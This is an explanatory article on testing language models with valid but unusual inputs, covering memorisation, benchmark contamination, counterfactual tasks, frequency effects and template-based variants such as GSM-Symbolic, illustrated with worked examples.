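# Testing language models on valid but unusual inputs

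## Why a high test score can mean two different things

Testing on valid but unusual inputs is a way to find out what a language model has learned. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers usually measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. To test a model on unusual inputs, a tester takes questions it answers well, rewrites them with unfamiliar names, words or notation that leave the required reasoning unchanged, and compares the two scores.

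A model may score high on a test because it has learned the rule the questions are about, such as how to add two numbers. Or the questions may resemble its training text so closely that it can answer them without the rule. Both explanations predict the same score on familiar questions, but different scores on questions unlike anything in the training text.

### What training rewards

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The model is given a stretch of text, usually from the internet, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Large training runs repeat this over trillions of tokens. A shorter second phase teaches the model to follow instructions.

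This procedure doesn't determine how the model arrives at a prediction. If a page contains "27 + 15 = 42", a model will predict the "42" whether it does the addition or has memorized the line.

The usual safeguard is a held-out test set. Researchers shuffle a collection of questions, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test questions are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training questions, so any accidental pattern in one set also appears in the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed how much this can hide. The paper studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A reader works that out from the grammar, but a cruder trick gives the same answer: say yes whenever all the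 words of the second sentence occur in the first. In the training part of MNLI, a standard collection for this task, 2,158 pairs supported the trick and 261 contradicted it, so it was right about 89% of the time where it applied.

They therefore built HANS, a test set in which the trick and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer on half the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, one of the best models of the day, scored about 84% on MNLI's test questions. BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the tricks fail, although guessing would give 50%.

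### Three things people call memorisation

Critics who object that a model has memorised a test may mean any of three things, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, *item recall*, the model has stored the question together with its answer. *Memory Dial* (2026) isolates item recall using a training method with an adjustable setting for how strongly the model learns repeated sequences. On the benchmark OpenBookQA, raising the setting from lowest to highest increased the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, by roughly 20 points on questions it had seen. Its accuracy on unseen questions changed by 0.2 points.

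In *pattern recall*, the model has never seen the question but has seen many others built the same way. The word-overlap trick is an example. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They took half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, generated new questions with the same logical structure, and trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, on worked solutions to the new questions. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half of MuSR they had left out. Accuracy did not change on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance on those puzzles to begin with. When they repeated the experiment with a set of programming problems, accuracy on a second benchmark did improve, from 55%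 to 67%. Whether a gain looks like pattern recall or a broader skill therefore depends partly on how different the tester's other questions are from the ones used in training.

A *frequency effect* can occur even when the model has stored none of the test questions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system that learned by predicting text will do better when the task, the input or, above all, the right answer is common in text, even where probability should make no difference. They had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 places is an old internet convention, over a hundred times more common online than a shift of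 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place version, but from the 12-place version it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 is long out of date, and these percentages don't describe current models. The prediction still applies to any model that learns by predicting text, though the size of the effect has to be measured again.

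Developers usually search the training data for test questions and delete what they find. This prevents item recall only for the questions the search catches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for short runs of text shared with benchmark questions and acknowledges that it will miss paraphrased or translated questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on the reworded duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data, the best single filter removed 6.5% of them. Developers sometimes miss exact copies too. The same data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

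Even a perfect search for copies of the test can't rule out pattern recall, which doesn't require a copy. Deleting material more widely makes a drop in scores hard to interpret. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), compares two matched training runs, one with the suspect material and one without, and scores on some benchmarks fell after the clean-up. But cleaning for one of them, the reading test DROP, meant discarding over 60,000 training examples, so the model may have lost its stored answers or may have had less practice at that sort of question. Filtering can't remove the frequency effect, because ordinary arithmetic is far more common in human writing than arithmetic in base 9.

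### One problem in four forms

The alternative is to leave the training data alone and change the question. An input is *valid* if it obeys the rules of its domain and has a determinate right answer. It is *unusual* if it is rare, by a stated measure, in the text a model is likely to have learned from. A *surface feature* is anything about the input that can change without changing the rule that determines the answer. The question in its usual form is the *original item*. A *variant* is a question made from it by changing the surface, or one stated condition, while the method of solution stays the same, and an original with all its variants forms a *family*. Here is a small one:

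| Form | Question | Answer | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mira has 27 apples. She buys 15 more and gives 2 to Ben. How many does she have now? | 40 | | |
| New names and numbers | Tomasz has 36 stamps. He buys 28 more and gives 3 to Lena. How many does he have now? | 61 | Story, wording, method (add, then subtract) | Names, objects, numbers, answer |
| Invented symbols | Here ◇ means "buys" and ▲ means "gives away". Mira has 27 apples. She ◇ 15 more and ▲ 2. How many does she have now? | 40 | Numbers, method, answer | The words that signal the operations |
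| One changed rule | All numbers here, including the answer, are in base 9. Mira has 27 apples. She buys 15 more and gives 2 to Ben. How many does she have now? | 41 | Story, wording, digits, method | The point at which a column carries, and so the answer |

In base 9 a column carries at nine instead of ten, so twelve is written 13, 27 plus 15 is 43, and subtracting 2 leaves 41. A model that answers 40 has probably used base 10. The numbers have to be chosen so that the two bases give different answers. If Mira had given away 4 apples, the correct answer would have been 38 in both.

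The different forms of the question test for different kinds of memorisation. If the names and numbers are new, a model can't answer by recalling that exact question, but it can still rely on a familiar pattern, since stories about buying things and giving them away are common in primary-school workbooks. The version in symbols removes some of the words that signal the pattern. The base 9 version goes further by making the usual answer wrong, which is why researchers call such questions counterfactual tasks.

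### Broken inputs and harder inputs

Many robustness tests damage the input. A problem containing "Mria has 27 appels" is misspelt but still has an answer, so it measures tolerance of noise. If all the words of the problem are shuffled, there may be no right answer. Such inputs are unusual but not valid in the sense used here, and a good score on them is hard to interpret.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from inference questions and computed how much of their above-chance accuracy current models kept. Models that answer directly kept 36–72% on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a collection whose writers had tried to fool strong models. The one model that reasons before answering kept similar shares on both. To test whether the models were recognising old MNLI questions, they made 368 new questions from text written after 1 September 2026.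 All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new questions in MNLI's style than on new questions written to avoid its giveaway cues, such as negation in contradictions. So the models were probably using cues that remained after the nouns were deleted. Their robustness came from recalling patterns and depended mostly on the benchmark.

A model's tolerance of damaged text also does not predict its tolerance of valid changes. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) altered test questions for six tasks and found that fluent changes of syntax or style generally hurt models' performance more than flipped letters did.

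Making a question harder can also lower the score. If Mira makes twelve purchases instead of one, or starts with 27,418,306 apples, the question is valid and perhaps unusual, but even a system that knows the rule has more chances to make a mistake. A lower score on such questions would therefore not be evidence about familiarity.

### The argument and its premises

The method rests on a short argument. Suppose that:

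1. every variant is valid and its answer key is correct;
2. the variants are no harder than the originals, to read or to solve, for anything that applies the rule;
3. the variants really are less familiar to the model than the originals.

A model that applies the rule regardless of familiarity should score the same on the originals and their variants, apart from chance variation. The *gap*, accuracy on originals minus accuracy on variants, should therefore be near zero. A model that depends on familiarity should show a positive gap.

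Real models can do some of each. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) points to verbs: a model can learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and store "went" as an exception. So suppose a model applies the rule to a share *r* of the items in both sets and answers the rest from familiarity. Write *s* for its success rate when it applies the rule and *m* for its success rate when it does not, with subscript 1 for originals and 2 for variants. Then

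gap = *r*(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (1 − *r*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂).

If the second premise holds, the first term is zero, and a gap of 10 points might mean that the model answers a fifth of the items from familiarity and does 50 points worse on those when the surface changes. If the premise fails, a model that applies the rule every time can show the same gap because the variants are easier to get wrong. The frequency effect is also part of the first term, since a model may follow the right procedure and still make more mistakes when the answer is rare text. A gap therefore shows that something other than the rule affects the score, but identifying it takes further checks.

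A gap of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because some other shortcut may work equally well on both sets.

### Forerunners

Most of these ideas are older than today's chatbots. HANS belongs to a line of challenge sets, which collect cases where a suspected shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also checked that people could answer their questions. Language experts scored 97% and crowdworkers 76%, with about the same accuracy whether the right answer was yes or no. The models' errors were almost all on questions with the same right answer, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain them. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the failures disappeared, though BERT still scored zero on some sentence types left out of those pairs.

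*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. It combines small tests of a single ability with changes to the input that should not affect the answer and changes that should shift it in a known direction. Templates generate the examples in bulk. Swapping the place name in a tweet changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment system 20.8% of the time. A model with 91.3% accuracy at spotting duplicate questions failed on 78% of the pairs in which one added word changed the meaning, as in "photographer" and "accredited photographer". The paper tested typing errors separately, under robustness.

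Unlike most variants, contrast sets keep the surface nearly constant and change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to questions from ten datasets, and scores fell on all ten, by as much as 25.7 points on DROP. Some of the DROP edits made questions harder by adding reasoning steps, so the drop does not measure reliance on shortcuts alone. But difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it, because the model did better on the questions with added steps than on those that only reordered events. The paper also warns that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model uses a wrong rule but cannot confirm that it uses the right one.

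Another line of work changes how data is split between training and test. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, started from the observation that a person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Their SCAN dataset pairs 20,910 commands, such as "jump around left after walk twice", with sequences of actions. With a random split, the best small network they trained got 99.8% of the test commands right. When the training set contained every combination of the other verbs but "jump" only on its own, the best network got 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because the turning action still occurred in many other training examples. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), disputed that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation.

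*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applied the idea to sentences closer to English. Networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas, and a word such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Accuracy was 96–99% on an ordinary test set but 16–35% on the new combinations. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced much of the failure to incidental details of how the formulas were written, which the second premise has to exclude.

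SCAN and COGS used training data written for the test, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations were new to the model. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens, usually unpublished, so testers have to estimate what is rare in the training data.

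## Choosing the rule to test and measuring how unusual an input is

Before making any variants, the designer of a test writes a short specification. It states the rule, the features of the input that may vary, the range in which the rule still gives exactly one answer, and the score that a perfect follower of the rule would get. For the letter-shifting cipher that GPT-4 had to decode, it might look like this:

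| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | To decode, move every letter back *n* places, going round from a to z |
| May vary | The shift *n* and the words of the message |
| Range | *n* from 1 to 25, stated in the question; English letters only; spaces and punctuation stay as they are |
| Expected score | 100% for every shift and every message |

The range needs the most care. Moving each letter of "vex" 13 places through the alphabet gives "irk", so a coded message can already be readable English, and a question that doesn't state the shift may have more than one defensible answer.

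The specification should include the expected score because some rules don't determine it. In chess, the rules for legal moves are the same on every board, so a player who knows them should always make a legal move. Finding a good move is harder on some boards than on others, even for an expert, so legality is a cleaner test than quality of play. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues applied this principle to most of their tasks, choosing ones that a simple procedure solves equally well whatever the words are.

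### Counting in public text

The designer then needs a measure of how unusual each input is. Testers usually count occurrences in public collections of web text, such as C4 and the Pile, as a stand-in for the unpublished training data. McCoy and colleagues found 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order in C4 and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse order. Ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4 for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending, so sorting backwards is unlikely to be hard in itself.

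For single words, testers can use existing frequency lists. These often use the Zipf scale, on which 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each additional point means ten times as many. For programming languages, testers can use counts of public code repositories.

Counts can mislead because the public collection isn't the model's own training data. A shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that, compared with C4, GPT-4's training data may have contained more explanations of ciphers, which tend to use small shifts, and fewer forum posts, which tend to use 13. A few models have open, searchable training data, which removes this problem. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) looked up token frequencies in the training corpus of the model OLMo.

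Even with the right corpus, a task is harder to count than a word. People often sort numbers in ascending order without naming the order, so a search for "ascending order" misses these cases. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoided this problem by inserting examples of a task into the training data at a chosen frequency, which only someone training a model can do.

A rare word also barely changes the average word frequency of a whole question, because most of the other words are common. According to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the 2,500 most common words make up about three-quarters of the tokens in several standard benchmarks. It's therefore better to measure the frequency of only the words that the tester changed.

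### Probability under a reference model

A language model can also supply the measure. The tester gives a text to a reference model, usually a small open one, and records the probability it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, the average negative log probability per token is

A(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all *T* tokens. A higher value means a less expected text. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability.

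Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their negative logs are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 8 and average 2. If we replace the last word with a rare one that the tokenizer splits into two tokens, with probabilities 1/1,024 and 1/2, the total rises to 1 + 2 + 3 + 10 + 1 = 17 bits and the average rises to 3.4.

The example also shows a problem with each measure. An ordinary text of twenty tokens, each with probability 1/4, totals 40 bits, so it would rank as more unusual by total than the sentence with the rare word. The average ranks them correctly, but it depends on how the model splits words into tokens. If the rare word had been a single token with probability 1/2,048, the total would still be 17 bits, but the average would be 4.25.

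A low probability can also have different causes, such as rare words, odd grammar or absurd content. And because it measures how unusual the text is, it can miss how unusual the task is. Changing "13" to "12" in a question about ciphers hardly affects the question's probability, although the task with 12 is far rarer.

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, used this kind of score to divide existing datasets. They scored every example with GPT-2, put the least probable ones in the test set and trained other models on the rest. To make the scores reflect what was normal for each dataset, they first trained GPT-2 on two-thirds of the examples and used it to score the remaining third, repeating this until every example had a score. On Spider, where a model turns questions into database queries, T5-base got 78.6% right with a random split and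 66.0% with the likelihood split. On SNLI, an inference dataset, RoBERTa-large fell from 90.5% to 82.4%.

They had scored examples by total log probability, which pushes long examples into the test set. As a control, they grouped the examples by length and took the least probable from each group. The drop on Spider then shrank from 12.6 points to 7.3, while the drop on SNLI grew from 8.1 to 11.3. When they used GPT-2 without the extra training, the control cut the drop on Spider from 18.0 points to 5.1, so length probably accounted for most of the original drop. They also tried perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average above, but it over-corrected and filled the test set with short examples, probably because the opening words of any text are hard to predict and a short text has few other words to offset them.

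Likelihood Splits are easy to make, but their rare examples aren't variants of the common ones. The rare examples also tend to have more complex sentences and need more complex queries, so difficulty rises along with unfamiliarity. Someone testing a finished chatbot can't choose its training set, but can still rank questions by probability and control for length.

### Rare words in grammar tests

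Swapping words inside a fixed sentence pattern gives a closer comparison. White and Arase (2026) did this in *FreqBLiMP*, using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs covering 67 patterns of English grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, for example "Victoria finds this book" over "Victoria finds these book". They generated 1,000 new pairs per pattern in each of three word-frequency bands (3.5–5.5, 2.4–3.2 and 1.2–2.2 on the Zipf scale).

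The rarer words made the sentences much less probable, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from the most common band to the rarest across seven base models. The word frequencies came from a public list, yet their rank correlations with each model's own probabilities were about 0.98 or higher, which gives some support for using outside counts for words.

The losses were largest where the grammar depends on facts about a particular word. One of the rarest pairs tests whether "herself" can refer to "a bhikkhuni", and someone who doesn't know that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun can't answer, however good their grammar. Such an item falls outside the specified range, because applying the rule requires knowing what the word means, and a model may not know that if the word is rare. The models did well on agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun, which the noun's ending usually shows.

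White and Arase ran an earlier version of the experiment in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.7% on the original BLiMP sentences, 72.5% after they swapped in other common words and 70.8% with the rarest words. Swapping in common words lowered the score by 7.2 points, probably because it produced less natural sentences, and rarity lowered it by only another 1.7. A tester who compared the originals directly with the rarest level would have attributed the whole drop of nearly nine points to rarity. The common level should therefore go through the same word swapping as the rare ones.

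### Task, input and output

A tester can vary the familiarity of the task, the input and the correct output separately. *Embers of Autoregression* did this, and its design is still the clearest example for a new test to follow, although its scores are old.

To isolate the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared tasks that need the same skills. They had GPT-4 decode messages encoded with each of the 25 possible letter shifts. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2, so the amount of counting can't explain the difference. It correctly joined the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) with 33% accuracy, but scored zero when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. To check whether the second formula was harder because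 its answers were rarer, they chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the first formula and zero on the second.

They built three matched sets of 100 sentences. The first came from a news site. For the second, a language model replaced some words in those sentences with unlikely ones of the same length, turning "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third contained the altered sentences with their words shuffled. Each sentence served as the output when GPT-4 had to decode it and as the input when GPT-4 had to encode it.

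Output probability had a larger effect than input probability. GPT-4 restored the order of reversed sentences 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy at encoding text with a shift of 13 fell from 21% for likely inputs to 11% for unlikely ones, and input probability had no significant effect on three other tasks.

The cipher shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 still scored 51% on likely sentences when the English was the output, but 21% when it was the input.

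McCoy and colleagues explain the asymmetry with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher only one output fits the input, so the first factor on the right should be enough to determine the output. But a model's estimate of that factor is never perfect, so several outputs remain possible. Suppose the model's estimate is 20 times higher for "their names were chanted" than for "their names were changed", but the version with "changed" is 50 times more likely in ordinary English. The product is then 2.5 times higher for "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake, writing "changed" when the correct word was "chanted".

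Output probability can therefore matter whenever a model is uncertain, while input probability should matter mainly when the model needs to have seen that particular input before. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, and GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most-mentioned public figures but 23% of the least-mentioned.

The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to five models and found broadly the same pattern. Claude 3 was a partial exception because it decoded some rare shifts well, but it still did best on shifts around 13.

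These models answered without working through the steps, which may have affected their results. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which produces a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

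The effect of task frequency almost disappeared on the original questions, where o1 scored close to 100% on several tasks, but it returned when the questions were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from first and second letters almost perfectly (100% and 99.9%), but used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. When a model scores near 100% on both versions of a task, a tester can still compare how many reasoning tokens it used on each.

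A newer approach measures the model's prior expectations directly, without an outside corpus. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes cipher questions whose inputs favour no particular shift, so any preference for one shift in the model's answers comes from its prior.

### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess provides more recent evidence, and public game databases provide the counts. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sorted positions by how much earlier play was likely to help with them. They used 500 of each type:

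- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, the share of illegal moves rose steeply as positions became less familiar. For Gemini 3 Flash it was 0.2% in familiar positions, 8.2% in intermediate ones and 51.6% in unfamiliar ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in familiar or intermediate positions, but 12.4% of its moves in unfamiliar ones were illegal.

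Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their best evidence that the models fail to apply the rules outside familiar settings, since the rules never change. But the random boards also put the player to move in check far more often, in 54% of positions compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check may only make moves that end it. In unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise. Nearly all its illegal moves were therefore failures to deal with check, which rarely arises in familiar openings.

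Check doesn't explain the whole increase in illegal moves. In positions without check, the older GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones. Claude's figure has a separate problem, because 200 of its 500 answers on unfamiliar boards hit a length limit. Of the other 300, 54.3% gave illegal moves.

The quality of the moves is harder to interpret. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, made no illegal moves, but its average loss per move rose from 0.04 pawns in familiar positions to 0.54 in unfamiliar, random ones. These positions are probably harder, or mistakes in them lose more.

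Pleiss and colleagues also suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. With more reasoning, the ratio of GPT-5's losses on unfamiliar boards to its losses on familiar ones grew from about 16 to 25. But the difference between those losses shrank from roughly 795 hundredths of a pawn to 287, so the conclusion depends on comparing them by ratio rather than by difference.

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports that a small model trained only on chess consistently made legal moves in new board configurations. The general-purpose models that failed on unfamiliar boards may have learned the rules less thoroughly.

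A test can avoid differences between boards by keeping the position and changing the rules. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti used atomic chess, a variant in which a capture also blows up neighbouring pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under these unfamiliar rules as under the ordinary ones. Co and Konuganti chose positions where the best ordinary move is a severe blunder in atomic chess, so the ratio describes traps, not typical play. Their *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* found that more reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

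### Three levels for one rule

The cipher can now serve for a worked choice. Fix the shift at 7, so that the frequency of the task stays constant, and vary only the probability of the answer, which had the more reliable effect. Start with "They crossed the river by boat" and change one letter of the last word. Suppose that a reference model reads each word as one token, and that the first five words total 16 bits:

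| Level | Last word | In code | Probability of last word | Bits for last word | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | boat | ivha | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual | goat | nvha | 1/256 | 8 | 4 |
| Very unusual | moat | tvha | 1/16,384 | 14 | 5 |

The probabilities are invented; a tester would take them from the reference model and preferably confirm their order with a second model. Crossing a river by moat makes no sense, but the item is still valid because the cipher gives one answer whether or not the message is sensible. The three messages have the same length, and their coded forms differ by a single letter. A model that always followed the rule would score 100% at every level.

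A model that favors probable text should do worse further down the table, and its errors should include answering "boat" when the code is "nvha" or "tvha". A model that only miscounts letters should not favor that word. The tester would write many such triples and set the boundaries between the levels before running the model. If the scores are close to 100% throughout, longer messages at all three levels would make any difference between the levels easier to detect.

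## Changing names, numbers and wording with templates

Writing variants one at a time, like the messages about a boat, a goat and a moat, is slow and error-prone. A program can write them in bulk from a *template*, which is a question with slots for names, numbers or symbols, plus a formula that computes the right answer for any set of values in the slots. Each set of values is called a *filling*.

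### From a solved question to a template

An example question is "Mira packs 48 eggs into boxes of 6 and sells 5 of the boxes. How many boxes does she have left?" She fills 48 ÷ 6 = 8 boxes and has 8 − 5 = 3 left.

The tester first marks everything that can change while the method stays the same:

*{Name} packs {total} {items} into boxes of {size} and sells {sold} of the boxes. How many boxes does {she/he} have left?*

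The program sets the pronoun to match the name. The answer becomes a formula, total ÷ size − sold. The tester then writes down the conditions that the original numbers happened to meet. The size must divide the total exactly, or there will be a part-filled box. The number sold must be smaller than total ÷ size, or Mira will sell boxes she doesn't have. The quantities should also be plausible, say a total of 24 to 120 and boxes of 4 to 12, and the items should be things that people sell in boxes.

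A program can now draw values at random and throw away the fillings that break a constraint:

| Filling | Formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasz, 84 candles, boxes of 7, sells 4 | 84 ÷ 7 − 4 = 8 | Keep |
| Lena, 90 lemons, boxes of 9, sells 3 | 90 ÷ 9 − 3 = 7 | Keep |
| Omar, 60 cups, boxes of 8, sells 4 | 60 ÷ 8 − 4 = 3.5 | Reject: 8 does not divide 60 |

Without the first constraint, the program would put 3.5 in the answer key. A model might reasonably answer 3, counting only full boxes, or 4, and the tester would mark either answer wrong.

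The fixed wording can vary too. The tester can write several phrasings and have the program pick one at random, but the formula has to give the right answer for every phrasing. Even a small rewording, such as "sells all but 5 of the boxes", can change the answer to the original question from 3 to 5.

### How GSM-Symbolic does it

The best-known set of templates comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They randomly picked 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of over 8,000 grade-school word problems, wrote a template for each and generated 50 variants from every template. The variants form 50 test sets, each with one variant of every original question, so each model gets 50 scores. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, though critics dispute how many of the drops exceed chance.

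People marked each template's slots, allowed values and conditions. Software then checked that none of the original values remained in the template's text, and that those values met the conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers also read ten random variants per template. After running all the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This last check takes little effort and can find wrong answer keys, but it misses a wrong key if two models make the same mistake and match it.

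*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the templates. A cook can peel *a* shrimps per minute and sauté *b* shrimps in *t* minutes, and the question is how long she will take to peel and sauté a given total. The answer is total ÷ *a* + (total ÷ *b*) × *t*. *a* ranges from 4 to 15, *b* from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, *t* from 5 to 20, and the total from 60 to 200 in steps of 10. Both *a* and *b* must divide the total evenly.

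These ranges allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, of which 2,096 meet the conditions. No combination with a total of 110, 130, 170 or 190 is valid, while totals of 120 and 180 account for about a third of the valid combinations. A program that draws combinations uniformly and rejects the invalid ones will therefore produce totals with many divisors more often, which may make the arithmetic easier than the tester intended.

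Because conditions rule out so many values, Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the number ranges slightly. Three-digit answers became more common than in GSM8K, which could make the variants harder. To check whether the arithmetic was harder, they extracted the calculations from the answers of one model, Gemma2-9B. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Most questions need several calculations, so the effect on scores could be larger than this 0.6-point difference. If a question needs four and the errors are independent, the score would drop by about two points.

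### Extra steps and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made templates that change more than the values. GSM-Symbolic-M1 removes one clause from the question, while P1 and P2 add one and two. They illustrate this with the price of a 60-minute phone call:

| Version | Pricing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Standard | Drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
| P1 | Also drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
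| P2 | Also has a 25% discount on bills over $10 | $18 |

Changing the prices in the standard version doesn't change how the problem is solved, so the new problems are true variants. P1 and P2 add clauses that require more calculation, so a lower score on them may only show that longer problems are harder. They are also a rough scale of difficulty, because an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

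Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that seems relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

GSM-NoOp measures resistance to distraction, since a reader has to decide whether the extra statement matters. This isn't obvious in some questions, such as one that asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A person could reasonably think the donation was meant to count.

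### Templates for harder mathematics

The approach is slightly older than GSM-Symbolic. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They turned each problem into three small programs that draw the values, write the question and compute the answer. The researchers reported "reasoning gaps" of 58% to 80% and treated them as a measure of memorisation.

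Those figures are relative losses, and they count a problem as solved only if the model gets the original and three new versions right. GPT-4 solved 26.0% of the originals and 10.8% of the problems in all versions, a relative loss of 58% but a difference of 15 points. Under such a strict count, random errors also produce a gap. If a model gets any version right 80% of the time, familiar or not, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only 41% of the time. That is a "reasoning gap" of 49% without any memorisation. The models also answered without a prompt to reason step by step, and Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to shrink the gap.

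In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) used university-level problems from the Putnam competition and wrote variations of 100 of them. In 37 they changed constants as well as variable names. One of these asks how many points on a grid, with coordinates from 0 to 2011, cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. With 4680 in place of 2011, it is 23,398. Both answers equal 5*n* − 2, where *n* is the largest coordinate, and the same argument gives this formula for any *n*.

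In the other 63 problems, only the variable names and wording change, so the old answer is still correct, and a model that has memorized it may not need to solve the problem.

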